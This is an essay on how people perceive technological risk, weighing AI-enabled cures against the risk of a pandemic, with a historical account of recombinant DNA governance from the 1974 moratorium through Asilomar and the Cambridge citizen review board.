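| Surgery | 75 | 45 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
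| Nuclear power | 58 | 64 | 5.1 | 6.0 | 5.3 |

Participants thought nuclear power was almost as beneficial as antibiotics but about three times as risky. An engineered virus would probably score at least as high as nuclear power in the last three columns, so dread would probably make people more cautious about technologies that might lead to one. The figures for surgery show that people can dread a medical treatment too, even though deaths from surgery happen one at a time.

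Unfamiliarity has a less predictable effect. In the 2013 data, newer technologies seemed riskier when the researchers held the other characteristics constant. But items that scored high on the unknown dimension as a whole seemed less risky, and the drop was about as large as the increase associated with dread. This is plausible because the items at the top of the risk list, such as handguns and smoking, kill in familiar ways. A disaster that no one has seen may fail to frighten people because they have no picture of it.

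Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, repeated the exercise with 382 people and 24 activities and technologies, including nine linked to current concerns such as global warming and fake news. Dread and unknown risk again explained the averages across all participants but fitted individual people's answers only modestly. The two dimensions are therefore less useful for predicting how any one person will judge a technology than for explaining why the public as a whole fears some technologies more than others.

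### How a benefit can make a risk look smaller

Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey also found that people who thought an activity more beneficial tended strongly to think it less risky. The 1978 and 2013 surveys had found almost no connection between perceived benefit and perceived risk, but in those surveys different people rated the benefits and the risks, so the researchers could compare only the averages.

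There is no good reason for technologies to follow this pattern. In *Cognitive Processes and Societal Risk Taking*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein observed that the benefits people most want come "sprinkled with the seeds of disaster", and gave the side effects of wonder drugs as an example. If anything, the most useful technologies should often be among the riskiest, because people have little reason to keep a dangerous technology that does them no good.

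In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Slovic traced the pattern to how much a person likes a technology. Someone who likes it will assume its benefits are large and its risks small. Finucane and colleagues named this shortcut the affect heuristic ("affect" is psychologists' word for feeling) in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits* (2000). In their first experiment, the link between high benefit and low risk grew stronger when participants had to answer quickly, as one would expect if they were relying on their feelings. In the second, participants read about only a technology's risks or only its benefits, and then changed their judgement of both.

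In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives from 1 to 10, read a short text about each technology, and rated them again. A text about large benefits reduced perceived risk by about 0.6 points. A text about high risks reduced perceived benefits by 1.0 point, and a text about low risks raised them by 0.7. A text about small benefits did not make the technologies seem riskier.

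News that AI has designed a promising drug for lung scarring might make people think an AI-assisted bioweapon is less likely, although the drug has no bearing on that risk. The same mental shortcut may lead someone who has just read about bioweapons to doubt that AI will do much for patients.

These are small shifts on a 10-point scale, and participants gave their second ratings immediately after reading the texts. Efendic and colleagues point out that their experiment does not prove that feelings cause the shift. Some people may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". The practical result would be much the same either way, because people who use one judgement for both questions are not weighing risks against benefits. *An integrative framework for mapping the psychological landscape of risk perception*, in which 973 people rated 54 consumer products, found a similar overlap.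 Benefits formed one of the three main dimensions behind people's perceptions of risk, alongside dread and individual responsibility.

### Named patients and anonymous millions

The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to care more about a particular person than about people who exist only as a statistic. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) gives the example of Jessica McClure, a toddler who had fallen down a well in Texas and whose family received more than $700,000 from strangers in 1987. Small and Loewenstein tested whether people give more simply because a victim has already been chosen, even if nobody knows anything about the victim. In the laboratory, participants gave more to people who had lost money when the losers had already been picked at random than when they were about to be picked. In a field study, people gave more to house a family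 when a charity had already chosen the family than when it was going to choose later.

*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) reports a later experiment that described the victim more fully. Participants could donate part of $5 they had just earned. Those who read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38, while those who read figures about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14. If people judge technologies the same way, they would probably give far more weight to the teacher than to the unknown victims of a future virus.

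But the effect seems much smaller than these experiments suggest. A 2016 review of 41 results found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. The effect appeared mainly in appeals for money that showed a photograph of a single poor child. Feldman, a psychologist in Hong Kong, notes that the three studies in the review with the most statistical power found almost nothing. One of them had 12,802 participants and found a correlation of 0.004. When Feldman and two colleagues reanalysed the results to allow for journals' preference for positive findings, the average fell to 0.002.

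Attempts to repeat the experiments have also failed. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the 2007 study. Identifying the victim had no measurable effect in that attempt. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) repeated a different classic experiment with 2,003 Americans. It found no difference in willingness to give to one identified victim and one unidentified victim, according to FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect*.

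Feldman worked on both replications and the reanalysis, so much of the criticism comes from one group. The replication of the 2007 study also used hypothetical donations, while the original participants gave up real money. Still, Feldman's findings match those of the large older studies. Campaigners who build the case for faster AI around a dying patient may gain less from it than they expect.

People also respond weakly to the number of lives at stake. *Helping one or helping many*, a review covering 95 samples and 13,259 people, found that people tend to help less as the group of victims grows. In 1997 David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. When the disease threatened 15,000 people, the median answer was 9,000. When it threatened 290,000, the median answer was 100,000. The institute had to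 save 11 times as many people to deserve the same grant because the disease threatened more people.

*Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* treats it as a mistake to place less value on the people an institute can help because there are others it cannot. This mistake makes a complete cure for a rare disease look better than a small improvement in a common one. Cardiovascular disease kills about 20 million people a year, so reducing those deaths by 1 percent would save 200,000 lives, far more than curing a disease that kills 5,000. When death tolls are very large, people may think of both a virus that kills 100 million and one that kills a billion simply as a terrible pandemic.

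People can neglect probabilities too. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee reported in 2001 that participants would pay a median of $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance of it. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, the medians were $1 and $18. The vivid prospect of pain seems to have made participants pay less attention to the odds. However, the finding may be unreliable. Many Labs 2, a 2018 project in which dozens of laboratories repeated well-known studies, failed to reproduce another experiment from the same paper, in which participants chose between cash and a kiss from a film star.

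If people do neglect probabilities, the effect depends on which outcome they imagine. They may reject even a tiny risk of a pandemic when they picture one, or treat a slim chance of a cure as certain when they picture a parent recovering from cancer.

People can also overlook very small risks. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* cites evidence that an annual risk of one in a million does not seriously concern people, while most find an annual risk of death of one in a thousand unacceptable. At the break-even cutoff of 1 in 10,000, each person's annual risk of death is about 1 in 800,000, because the virus would kill about one person in 80. Someone thinking of their own safety might well ignore that risk, even though the programme no longer saves lives on balance at that point.

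### Harm from acting and harm from waiting

Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron (1990) asked participants to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 out of every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. Participants gave the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would vaccinate their own child. Parents who wanted only to keep their child alive should accept any rate below 10 in 10,000. Most participants set a lower limit, and their limits averaged about 5 in 10,000. Ritov and Baron attributed this to omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm from failing to act.

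Omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than the same harm caused by not acting, should push people towards refusing to license a dangerous technology, even though refusal lets patients die of diseases they already have. If people treated the break-even programme as Ritov and Baron's reluctant participants treated the vaccine, they would count a death from the disaster as twice as bad as a death from disease. The highest risk they would accept would then fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, which is a small change compared with the disagreement among experts about the risk itself.

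Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb questioned the vaccination results in 2003, when they used different scenarios and ways of answering and found no general preference for leaving a child unvaccinated. Participants' choices depended more on which outcome they expected to regret. A 2022 review by Siu Kit Yeung, Tijen Yay and Feldman did find a moderate omission bias across many kinds of study, but it was stronger when people judged morality and blame than when they made decisions.

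That difference could matter a great deal for governments. Families blame the regulator who approves a drug that kills people, but patients who die while a good drug waits for approval seldom know that it would have saved them. An official who fears blame may therefore be more cautious than the public would be making the same decision.

### Extinction compared with a disaster people survive

Jones's model gives extinction no weight beyond the individual deaths, though Jones suspects that many people would give it more. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested a similar intuition in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), with 2,507 participants in Britain and the United States.

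"The Psychology of Existential Risk" asked participants a question taken from the philosopher Derek Parfit. They considered three outcomes, in which a catastrophe kills nobody, 80 percent of humanity, or everyone. They then said which step was worse, from the first outcome to the second or from the second to the third. Parfit had argued that the last step is much worse because only it takes away humanity's future. Most participants disagreed. They thought extinction was bad and that people should prevent it, but in a British sample only 23 percent judged the last step worse.

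The answers changed when the researchers changed the question.

| Version of the question | Share who judged the last step worse |
|---|---|
| Original version | 23% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% |
| The catastrophe sterilises people and kills nobody | 47% |
| Participants read a reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% |
| Survivors would go on to build a utopia | 77% |

The researchers concluded that people focus on the immediate deaths. In the sterilisation version, where nobody dies early, twice as many participants saw that losing the whole future was a separate harm. The reminder had a similar effect, so many people apparently care about the future but do not think of it unprompted. It would be rash to conclude from the 23 percent that the public gives the future no weight, or from the 77 percent that it agrees with Parfit.

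When people focus on the immediate deaths, extinction seems only somewhat worse than a disaster that kills most of humanity, so a gamble that risks extinction looks better to them than to someone who counts future generations. The last row complicates matters for AI enthusiasts who promise an age without disease, because they describe something close to the utopia in the experiment and so give their audience a reason to think extinction even worse. However, the participants compared only how bad the outcomes were, and were not asked to weigh a probability of extinction against a cure.

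### One programme described in two ways

Suppose a government laboratory can use an AI system to design medicines that would save 10,000 lives a year, including the teacher's. Each year there would also be a 1 in 100,000 chance that someone misuses the system to make a virus that kills 100 million people. That is an expected loss of 1,000 lives a year, so by the break-even calculation the programme is worth having.

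Two newspapers accurately describe the same programme. One reports that the laboratory is already running a trial version and that ministers are considering shutting it down. It shows a photograph of a teacher who will probably die without the next medicine, and mentions a "very small" risk of misuse. The other reports that ministers are considering authorising the full programme. It explains that the programme would expose everyone in the world to the risk of an engineered pandemic without asking them, and would prevent only 10,000 of the roughly 60 million deaths each year.

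| Habit of thought | Likely effect of the article about the teacher | Likely effect of the article about the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Dread | Little, because the article barely describes the disaster | Favours refusal |
| Affect heuristic | The medicine makes the risk look smaller | The pandemic makes the medicine look less useful |
| Identifiable victim effect | Favours the medicine, perhaps very slightly | None, because nobody has a name |
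| Insensitivity to numbers | One death averted may matter almost as much as 10,000 | 10,000 lives look trivial beside 60 million |
| Omission bias | Favours carrying on, because shutting down is an act | Favours refusal, because authorising is an act |

Readers of the two articles could reach opposite conclusions about the same programme. Small changes to the articles could reverse some of the effects. For example, if the second article opened with a named technician who had died after an accident in a similar laboratory, the identifiable victim effect would favour caution.

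Most people hear about both the benefit and the possible catastrophe, so these habits influence their judgment in opposite directions. Nobody can add up the effects to predict the overall judgment, because researchers measured them on different scales, such as points on a questionnaire, dollars given to charity and deaths per 10,000 vaccinated children. An effect that is large on one scale may be small in an actual decision about a technology. People also differ, as the 2025 study of dread found.

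### Mistakes and defensible values

Economists have often treated these habits as errors that governments should correct. Zeckhauser and Viscusi (1990), in *Risk within reason*, argue that society puts too much weight on striking but unlikely dangers, on risks from acting, and on new technologies whose risks are hard to estimate. As a result, it does too little about common causes of death such as car crashes and poor diet. Linnerooth-Bayer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk*, asks whether society really mismanages risk by trying hardest to prevent disasters, even though most early deaths have other causes.

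Some of these habits are hard to defend. People make a factual mistake when they think a bioweapon is less likely because AI has designed a good lung drug, or when they doubt the drug because bioweapons are frightening. Valuing 9,000 lives saved from a disease that kills few people above 50,000 saved from one that kills many is also an error, at least for anyone who thinks each life counts equally.

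Voluntariness is a different consideration, and a reasonable one, even if Starr's figure of 1,000 may be worthless as a measurement. A skier chooses the danger, gets the enjoyment and can stop. The farmer who cannot get the teacher's drug has no such choice about the risk of a pandemic. Someone who demands a much lower risk in the farmer's case may understand the probabilities well but object to the unfairness and the lack of consent.

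People dread risks that are catastrophic, uncontrollable and imposed on them. Each of those features can be a good reason for caution, but fear is poor evidence about how likely a disaster is.

Omission bias is the most difficult case. Parents who refuse a vaccine that would kill 7 children in 10,000, when the flu would kill 10, leave their own child in greater danger, with no clear gain to the child. But a government that approves a risky technology endangers other people for the sake of patients. Some legal philosophers hold that avoiding serious harm should take priority over providing benefits, because such harm takes away people's ability to live as they choose. On that view, the farmer has a complaint against the ministers for approving the programme that the teacher would not have if they had refused it.

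The teacher could answer that fatal lung disease also takes away people's ability to live as they choose, and that a government that shuts down the only programme working on a cure has done something to the patients. Whether the government has harmed the teacher or only failed to help depends on what people think it owes each of them.

Correcting a bias may not improve decisions. When Small, Loewenstein and Slovic taught participants about the identifiable victim effect, they gave less to the identified victim and no more to other victims. The failed replication makes that result doubtful. If it holds, removing patients' stories from the debate about AI could make people care less about the teacher and no more about the victims of a pandemic.

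## Recombinant DNA and the question of who decides

Ministers who approve or refuse a risky programme decide for everyone, and those who lose by the decision may ask what gave the ministers that right. The question became practical in the 1970s, after biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. The product, called recombinant DNA, promised new medicines, but several of its inventors worried that it could also start an epidemic. Over three years, the scientists, a federal agency and a city council each set limits on the work. Enough time has passed since then to compare their hopes and fears with what happened.

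### A halt called by scientists

In July 1974 eleven American scientists published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments. The scientists explained that researchers copied recombinant DNA by inserting it into *E. coli*. Strains of this bacterium live in the human gut and can swap genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. A gene inserted in a laboratory might therefore spread among people, animals or plants, with effects that nobody could predict.

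The letter asked for a halt to two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, into bacteria that might carry it into people. The signatories admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that the halt might prevent some worthwhile experiments.

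The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and reports that many scientists protested but all complied. The signatories had more to gain from the research than almost anyone. Herbert Boyer, one of the eleven, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech two years later.

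### Matching the laboratory to the danger

The letter also called for an international meeting, which took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. The organisers invited about 150 scientists, most of them molecular biologists, and a few lawyers and journalists, but nobody to speak for the general public. Science for the People, an organisation of politically radical scientists, stayed away and sent an open letter that accused molecular biologists of taking a decision that belonged to everyone. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers, later told Michigan Public (2025) that concern about the dangers had led to the meeting, but most of the scientists there were more excited about the research than worried.

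The participants agreed that most of the research should go ahead with safeguards. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment and matched them to types of experiment.

| Level of risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
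| Low | Joining DNA from most cold-blooded animals to bacterial DNA | No pipetting by mouth, limited access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals or animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in the room, bacteria that survive poorly outside it |
| High | Work that could produce a severe danger to staff or the public | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weak bacteria |

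The participants ruled out some experiments for the time being, including copying DNA from highly dangerous germs or genes for toxins. The most important safeguard was to use strains of bacteria too feeble to live outside the laboratory, so that a spill would matter much less. They believed that such strains could make the work safer "by many orders of magnitude".

The scheme did not require probabilities. Berg and colleagues wrote that estimates of the risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first", and that the rules should start strict and change as knowledge improved. The scheme also did not weigh benefits, because the techniques had no practical applications in 1975. The organisers could say only that there was every reason to expect useful ones. Both the benefits and the dangers were speculative, and the participants responded by reducing the danger rather than asking how much danger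 a cure would justify.

They also kept the discussion narrow. The summary statement concerns organisms that escape by accident. It does not cover biological weapons or the alteration of human genes, and it leaves the large-scale use of the technique in industry, medicine and farming for later. It also does not address whether anyone besides scientists should have a say in which risks are acceptable. The narrow agenda probably helped 150 people agree within a few days. It also limited their agreement to the part of the problem that molecular biologists knew most about.

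On June 23, 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds much of America's medical research, issued guidelines based on the same approach. They graded physical containment from P1 to P4 and the weakness of the bacteria from EK1 to EK3. Scientists had to follow the guidelines to get NIH money, but companies spending their own money did not. The NIH was therefore regulating research it also existed to promote.

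### Nine residents of Cambridge

On the same day, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing about a P3 laboratory that Harvard University wanted to build. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who opposed the research, asked the Harvard delegation to avoid jargon because most people in the room were laypeople. "Refrain from using the alphabet," he told them, according to the transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976). After a second packed hearing on July 7, the council voted five to four to halt all work at the P3 and P4 levels for three months, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) reports. It later extended the halt by another three months.

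The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. In a letter to the council, Sullivan (1976) explained why its members would not be experts in the field. He argued that if the board had supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, the two sides would spend their time competing for the neutral votes. A board of biologists would be no better, because biologists had started the dispute and few of them still had an open mind. Sullivan also mentioned public concern about scientists controlling experiments in which they had an interest.

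Sullivan named nine residents. Four had medical training: a nun who worked as a nurse at a Catholic hospital, the city's health commissioner, a specialist in infectious diseases and a public health nurse. The others were a former mayor who ran a business, a former councillor, a structural engineer, a community volunteer and Sheldon Krimsky, an urban policy scholar. No member had done research in biology, according to Cambridge Day. The board was lay in the sense that no member had a career at stake, but it was not a cross-section of the city, and Sullivan chose its members personally rather than at random.

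The City of Cambridge (1976) asked the board to consider whether P3 research might harm public health within the city. The board could hire consultants, inspect plans for the laboratories, demand reports from the safety committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and take questions from residents. Its mandate did not cover the research's benefits or the risk to people in Boston, across the river, even though a dangerous bacterium could have spread there.

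For four months the members met twice a week and heard both sides, as a jury would. They took 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. The board unanimously recommended that the research proceed under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. It had concluded that nobody could promise complete safety, and that the pursuit of knowledge could justify a risk to the public only if informed citizens were willing to accept it. By that standard, the board was deciding whether to consent on the city's behalf.

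On February 7, 1977, the council turned the recommendations into law by nine votes to none. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required laboratories to do several things that the NIH did not:

- Each institution had to write a safety manual, train all its laboratory staff, and include a technician and an outside member of the community on its safety committee.
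- P3 experiments had to use bacteria weakened to at least the EK2 standard.
- Laboratories had to test the new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, and try to check whether any were surviving in the guts of their workers.
- They had to investigate unusual illnesses among workers and report them to the city's health commissioner.

A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review every proposal and visit the laboratories. Anyone who broke the rules faced a fine of $200 a day, a small sum for Harvard, but the commissioner could also close the laboratory. The ordinance banned any experiment that the NIH considered too hazardous for P3 containment with EK2 bacteria. The city thus set an upper limit on risk without having to estimate the probability of an epidemic, which nobody knew. The limit depended on the precautions an experiment needed, which inspectors could check.

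Mayor Vellucci had proposed a complete ban. When that failed, he voted for the ordinance but filed an affidavit recording his strong opposition to it, according to The Harvard Crimson's *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The biologist George Wald, a Nobel laureate, had also opposed the research, yet he praised the board for educating itself so well and for its "sober judgement". So did Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually*. Because Wald had lost, his praise is better evidence than Meselson's that the process was legitimate, meaning that it gave people reason to accept even a decision they disagreed with.

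Two things limit how much this success shows. According to Cambridge Day, the scientists in favour had both the more polished argument and the existing data on their side, and a lay board may find it hard to tell how much each contributed to its verdict. The board could also compromise easily by allowing the research with added safeguards, an option not available to someone deciding whether to release a technology that no laboratory can contain. Organised citizen forums have since given ordinary people a similar chance to study a subject before deciding, though they usually select participants at random and give them much less time.

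### The cures on offer

Supporters of the research promised the Cambridge board plants that could take nitrogen from the air, a better understanding of cancer cells and cheaper insulin, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA There Is Time to Think* (1976), an editorial published while the board was sitting. Harvard scientists had already spoken of the ultimate benefits at the council hearings. In August, the Los Angeles Times' *A New Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (1976) suggested that genetic engineering might bring "rather spectacular" benefits in the long term and could help scientists learn to cope with cancer.

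Some of these promises were much more concrete than others. The case for insulin was straightforward, because scientists knew what the hormone did, which patients needed it and roughly how a bacterium might be made to produce it. The link with cancer was only a suspicion that the disease had something to do with DNA. But the patients who needed insulin were also the best able to wait. Diabetics in 1976 already took insulin extracted from pigs and cattle, so a delay of six months would have left few of them worse off. The same delay would have mattered more to someone like the retired teacher, who had a fatal disease and no adequate drug.

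Critics disputed the promise of a cancer cure. In testimony collected in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), one critic argued that preventing cancer would achieve more than searching for a cure, and worried that the search itself might produce new cancers. The critic said it was "much too easy to argue that one's own work is the most important kind", and wanted the committees that reviewed the research to include people other than virologists and molecular geneticists.

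Others questioned who would gain. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* described molecular biologists briefing Wall Street and universities applying for patents. Patients who might benefit and companies that will certainly profit can both say that a technology will save lives, and the critics thought the public was hearing mostly from the companies. Their objection is about how far anyone should trust an interested party's estimate of the risk, and it leaves open whether the medicine would work.

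The board based its conditions on how hazardous an experiment was, regardless of the medical benefits researchers expected from it. A laboratory studying cancer had to meet the same rules as one studying fruit flies if their experiments were equally hazardous.

### The epidemic that did not come

In 1978 scientists at Genentech and the City of Hope, a medical centre in California, got *E. coli* to make human insulin. The FDA approved the insulin in 1982, and it became the first medicine made with recombinant DNA to reach the market. The zoologist Matthew Cobb says that anyone who uses insulin, or loves someone who does, should be grateful for genetic engineering and for Asilomar (Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*).

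The safeguards did affect the race to make human insulin. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard wanted to copy the natural human gene, which the guidelines allowed only in a P4 laboratory, so it had to take its experiments to a military research centre in England. Genentech's partners instead built the gene from chemicals, which put their work outside the strictest rules, and they produced insulin first. The restrictions burdened one laboratory but did not obviously delay treatment for patients, because there was a safer way to make the same medicine.

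The NIH loosened its guidelines from 1978 onwards, as tests suggested that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the gut and was very hard to turn into a dangerous germ. By the early 1980s, most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. McKibben's *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* (1980) reports that Cambridge's council revived its review board in 1980 to study commercial manufacturing. The city later became a world centre of biotechnology, and GBH's *Fifty years later Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) says the hearings "paved the way" for this. That may give them too much credit in a city with both Harvard and MIT, but public control clearly did not drive the research out.

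No epidemic has come from recombinant DNA research of the kind discussed at Asilomar. Some people conclude that the fears were exaggerated, and others that the precautions worked. The absence of an epidemic is consistent with both explanations, so it cannot show which is correct.

As in the break-even calculation, 50 years without a disaster are weak evidence of safety by themselves. Even if the chance of a disaster were nearly 6 percent a year, far too high for a danger that could kill millions, there would be a one in twenty chance of going 50 years without one.

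There is better evidence that the original danger was small. Scientists have done vast numbers of these experiments, most of them under the relaxed rules, so if each had carried a one in a million chance of disaster, one would probably have happened by now. The tests on *E. coli* also help explain why none has. But this evidence arrived after 1976, and a cautious decision can be right given what people knew at the time, even if the danger turns out to be imaginary. The Asilomar organisers themselves wrote that many of the hazards might prove less serious or less likely than they suspected.

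The record also provides little evidence about the dangers that Asilomar left out. In the 1970s and 1980s, the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme used genetic engineering to make disease-causing bacteria resistant to antibiotics, which is close to the first type of experiment that the 1974 letter had asked scientists to stop. A voluntary moratorium among researchers who published their work could not restrain a secret state programme. Experiments that deliberately make viruses more dangerous later needed separate rules.

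### What odds Americans would accept

Unlike the Cambridge board, which heard 100 hours of evidence and argument, most Americans heard none. In the autumn of 1986 the polling firm Louis Harris & Associates telephoned 1,273 adults for the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency that advised Congress. Capron and Krimsky both sat on the study's advisory panel, and the agency published the study as *New Developments in Biotechnology* (1987).

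Interviewers asked respondents whether they would approve of a genetically engineered organism that would greatly increase farm production and pose no direct risk to humans, but might wipe out some local species of plants or fish. They began with a 1 in 100 chance of this loss and offered lower odds until the respondent approved. They also asked everyone about an unknown risk. The chapter *Environmental Applications of Biotechnology* gives the results.

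| Chance of losing local species | Would approve |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 40% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 55% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 65% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 71% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 74% |
| "Unknown, but very remote" | 45% |
| "Unknown" | 31% |

The highest risk the typical respondent would accept lay between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Making the organism a thousand times safer, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, raised approval by only 19 percentage points, and 18 percent still refused. Repeated questioning may have raised the later approval figures a little, because people who have said no several times can feel they ought to say yes eventually.

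Fewer respondents approved of an unknown risk than of a 1 in 100 risk, although the unknown risk might be far smaller. When scientists told them a risk was unknown but very remote, the kind of assurance biologists gave in the 1970s, respondents treated it as worse than a 1 in 1,000 risk. Their refusal to guess at the odds is defensible if someone who cannot state the odds may also be unable to control them.

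The agency concluded that the public was "not risk averse", at least about local ecological damage. But the survey question involved no risk of death, and the survey did not ask about germs escaping from a laboratory, the danger that had worried Cambridge. We can therefore infer almost nothing from its odds about what chance of a pandemic people would accept in exchange for a cure.

The survey shows how much a technology's purpose affects public approval. When interviewers told people to assume no direct risk to humans, 96 percent approved of genetic engineering for new cancer treatments and 91 percent for new vaccines, compared with 66 percent for larger game fish. Interviewers then mentioned a very remote risk to the environment and asked about some of the uses again. Approval fell by almost the same amount for each, from 87 to 73 percent for disease-resistant crops and from 66 to 53 percent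 for game fish. If people had been weighing the risk against the benefit, approval should have fallen more for uses with smaller benefits, such as larger game fish.

People were also more willing to accept particular treatments than the technology in general. Although 42 percent thought it morally wrong to change the genes in human cells, 83 percent approved of doing so to cure a usually fatal genetic disease. And 46 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that engineered organisms released into the environment would mutate into a deadly disease, yet 82 percent wanted genetic research to continue. Quoting only one of these figures can make the public seem more accepting or more fearful than it was.

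*The Future of Biotechnology* reports that 77 percent of respondents thought strict regulation was necessary. Asked who should decide on large-scale commercial use, 37 percent chose a government agency, 29 percent an outside scientific body and 13 percent the company that developed the product. Only 5 percent said the public, voters or the community, but interviewers had not offered that answer. Respondents trusted scientists as sources of information more than as decision-makers. Some 86 percent were inclined to believe university scientists about a product's risks. If a federal agency called a product safe and a national environmental group disagreed, 63 percent would believe the group and 26 percent the agency.

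### Medicines and food in Europe

By the late 1990s, recombinant insulin was routine and companies were selling genetically modified food, so researchers could compare two uses of the same technology. In *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, Gaskell (2000) analysed a 1999 survey of 16,082 people across the European Union. Respondents said whether each of seven applications was useful, risky and morally acceptable, and whether society should encourage it. Most people with a clear position fell into one of three groups.

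| | Medicines | Food |
|---|---|---|
| Support it and see no risk | 40% | 22% |
| Support it despite seeing a risk | 47% | 25% |
| Oppose it | 13% | 53% |

Nearly half of this "decided public" thought the medicines were risky but supported them anyway. Opposition to modified food had risen from 39 percent in 1996. These figures exaggerate how settled opinion was because they leave out more than half of the sample, who skipped a question or gave a less common combination of answers. In the whole sample, 24 percent clearly opposed modified food and 6 percent clearly opposed the medicines. Countries also varied widely. Among the decided, 25 percent opposed modified food in the Netherlands and 81 percent in Greece.

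In *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004) used the same survey to argue that people who rejected GM food mainly saw no point in it, whereas experts tended to assume that they had overestimated its dangers. In a statistical model of support for the seven applications, usefulness and moral acceptability each had a weight between 0.5 and 0.7, while the weight for risk was between 0.2 and 0.35. The researchers found no sizeable group that would encourage a technology it considered useless or immoral, but many people would encourage one they considered risky. In discussion groups in ten countries, people asked why anyone should run any risk for new food when the shops were already full.

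Another part of the same study is less clear-cut. Some 62 percent of respondents thought that modified food carried a risk and would not bring benefits to many people, and 83 percent of this group opposed it, so at most 17 percent were in favour. Support was 52 percent among people who saw both a benefit and a risk, at least 35 points higher, and 81 percent among those who saw a benefit and no risk, a further 29 points higher. Risk seems to matter a good deal to people who believe there is something to gain.

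It is also uncertain which judgement came first. The experiments on the affect heuristic found that people who dislike a technology tend to call it both useless and dangerous, so some of these respondents may have rejected modified food first and then denied that it had benefits. The wording of the questions also favoured the medicines. The medicine question mentioned insulin for diabetics, which had been on sale for 17 years, while the food question mentioned protein content, shelf life and taste. Europeans were therefore comparing a proven treatment with a minor convenience, soon after the outbreak of mad cow disease had made them nervous about food.

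Consent may explain some of the difference as well. Diabetics choose to take insulin under a doctor's care, whereas shoppers could not refuse unlabelled modified ingredients, a denial of choice that Gaskell calls "the crucial concern". The pattern lasted. Pincock's *More Europeans back biotech* reports a survey of 25,000 Europeans that found growing enthusiasm for medical biotechnology alongside continued rejection of modified food. But neither the medicines nor the foods threatened mass death among people who did not consume them. Europeans were willing to overlook the risks of a useful medicine when those risks fell mainly on patients, but they might not do the same for a medicine whose development endangered everyone.

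### Asilomar after fifty years

Scientists have often held up Asilomar as a model. Without any government order, the researchers involved stopped promising work before anyone had been hurt, published their doubts, and accepted restrictions on their own careers. Outsiders could not have identified the hazard in 1974, because only the people doing the experiments knew what the next ones would be. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, people have asked whether gene editing and then artificial intelligence had reached "another Asilomar moment".

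The scholar J. Benjamin Hurlbut (2025) thinks this admiration is misplaced. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut argues that the meeting's real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves to keep the public's trust. Self-government may secure their freedom for a while, but in Hurlbut's view it has produced "reactive distrust". The 1986 survey fits this only partly. Eleven years after Asilomar, Americans still trusted university scientists more than any other source on the risks of biotechnology, so if self-government destroyed that trust, it did so slowly. But the same people wanted strict regulation, and most did not choose scientists to make the decision.

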